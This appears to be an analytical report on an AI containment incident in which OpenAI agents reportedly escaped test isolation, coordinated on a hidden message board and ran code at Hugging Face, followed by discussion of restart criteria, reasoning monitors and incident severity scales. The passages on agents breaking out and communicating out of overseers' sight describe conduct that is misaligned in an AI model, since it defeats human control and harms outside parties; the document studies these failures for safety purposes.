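OpenAI had relied on an untested repair before the Hugging Face break-in. On 4 July, heavy activity by its agents crashed an internal service that supplied software to the test machines. The security team blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board, and three days later they were running code at Hugging Face.

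The repair dealt with the faults the security team knew about. In late May, a different team had seen an agent using the earlier message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the board existed or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported several such missed warnings. The case resembles NASA's first wet helmet, which the ground team blamed on a drink bag, except that here the repair failed almost immediately. If OpenAI had tested the rebuilt service with closely watched agents for a day or two, it would probably have noticed the failure.

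OpenAI was more cautious after the Hugging Face intrusion. It quarantined the unreleased model that had done most of the damage and later began its two-week training pause. On 26 August its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI said it would first use smaller-scale training and tests to assess the models' behaviour, validate its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run two days later, according to its *Path to Astra*.

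A pause is a good response to an unexplained failure because it limits exposure even when nobody knows the cause. Deciding when to restart is harder, and OpenAI's published conditions include no pass mark. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, so one pass mark might have been a breakout rate below one in 1,200. To be 95 per cent confident of meeting it, OpenAI would have needed about 3,600 independent runs that resembled the real ones, with no breakouts.

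Smaller-scale tests may not resemble full runs closely enough to show whether they are safe. OpenAI found that severe kinds of unauthorised communication became more common as one training run went on. The agents behind the incident had also used unusually large amounts of reasoning. Short runs with less reasoning could therefore look safe even if a full run would be unsafe.

OpenAI's new monitoring rule is more reassuring than the repairs, because the monitors may catch an agent that escapes through a flaw nobody has found yet. The rule covers all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Its value depends on how accurately a model writes out its reasoning, and OpenAI later found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor.

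OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. It could borrow from the FAA's rule for interim measures by having a named executive accept the risk of each restart for a limited time.

### Whether raters would agree on a scale

The OECD has proposed terms for ranking events: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. Applying them takes a lot of judgement, especially in deciding what makes a hazard serious.

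Nuclear regulators use a more developed scale, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, which runs from 1 to 7. They separately assess harm to people and the environment, damage to a plant's barriers, and how many layers of protection remained. An event at a plant that harmed nobody can still reach level 3 if no protection was left, but no higher on that ground alone, so near misses are counted but rank below the worst disasters.

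On a similar scale for AI, the Hugging Face intrusion would rank near the top of the range for near misses because of the protections that failed, even without counting the harm it did. The isolation failed, the monitors were not running, and Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. The Medicare portal's continued separation from patient records would lower that incident's rating.

There is little evidence that people would apply such a scale consistently. In Karanikas and Kaspers's study, airline investigators who rated past events reached only low to moderate agreement. A closer comparison is CVSS, which scores software security vulnerabilities from 0 to 10. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, a 2023 survey of CVSS users by Julia Wunder and colleagues, asked 59 participants to score the same vulnerabilities a second time, and 68 per cent gave different severity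 ratings.

Researchers who test an AI scale will also need to correct for chance, because most incidents are minor and raters can agree on those without much thought. A common measure is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two people rate 100 incidents, each calls 80 of them minor and 20 serious, and they agree on 80. They would agree on 0.8² + 0.2², or 68 per cent, by chance alone. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, much lower than the raw agreement of 0.80. They would both call only ten incidents serious and would disagree about another 20.

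A fair test would have the raters score actual harm, possible harm and implications for later systems separately. They would probably agree most on actual harm, since much of it is documented. To agree on possible harm, they would first have to agree on which safeguards would have worked.
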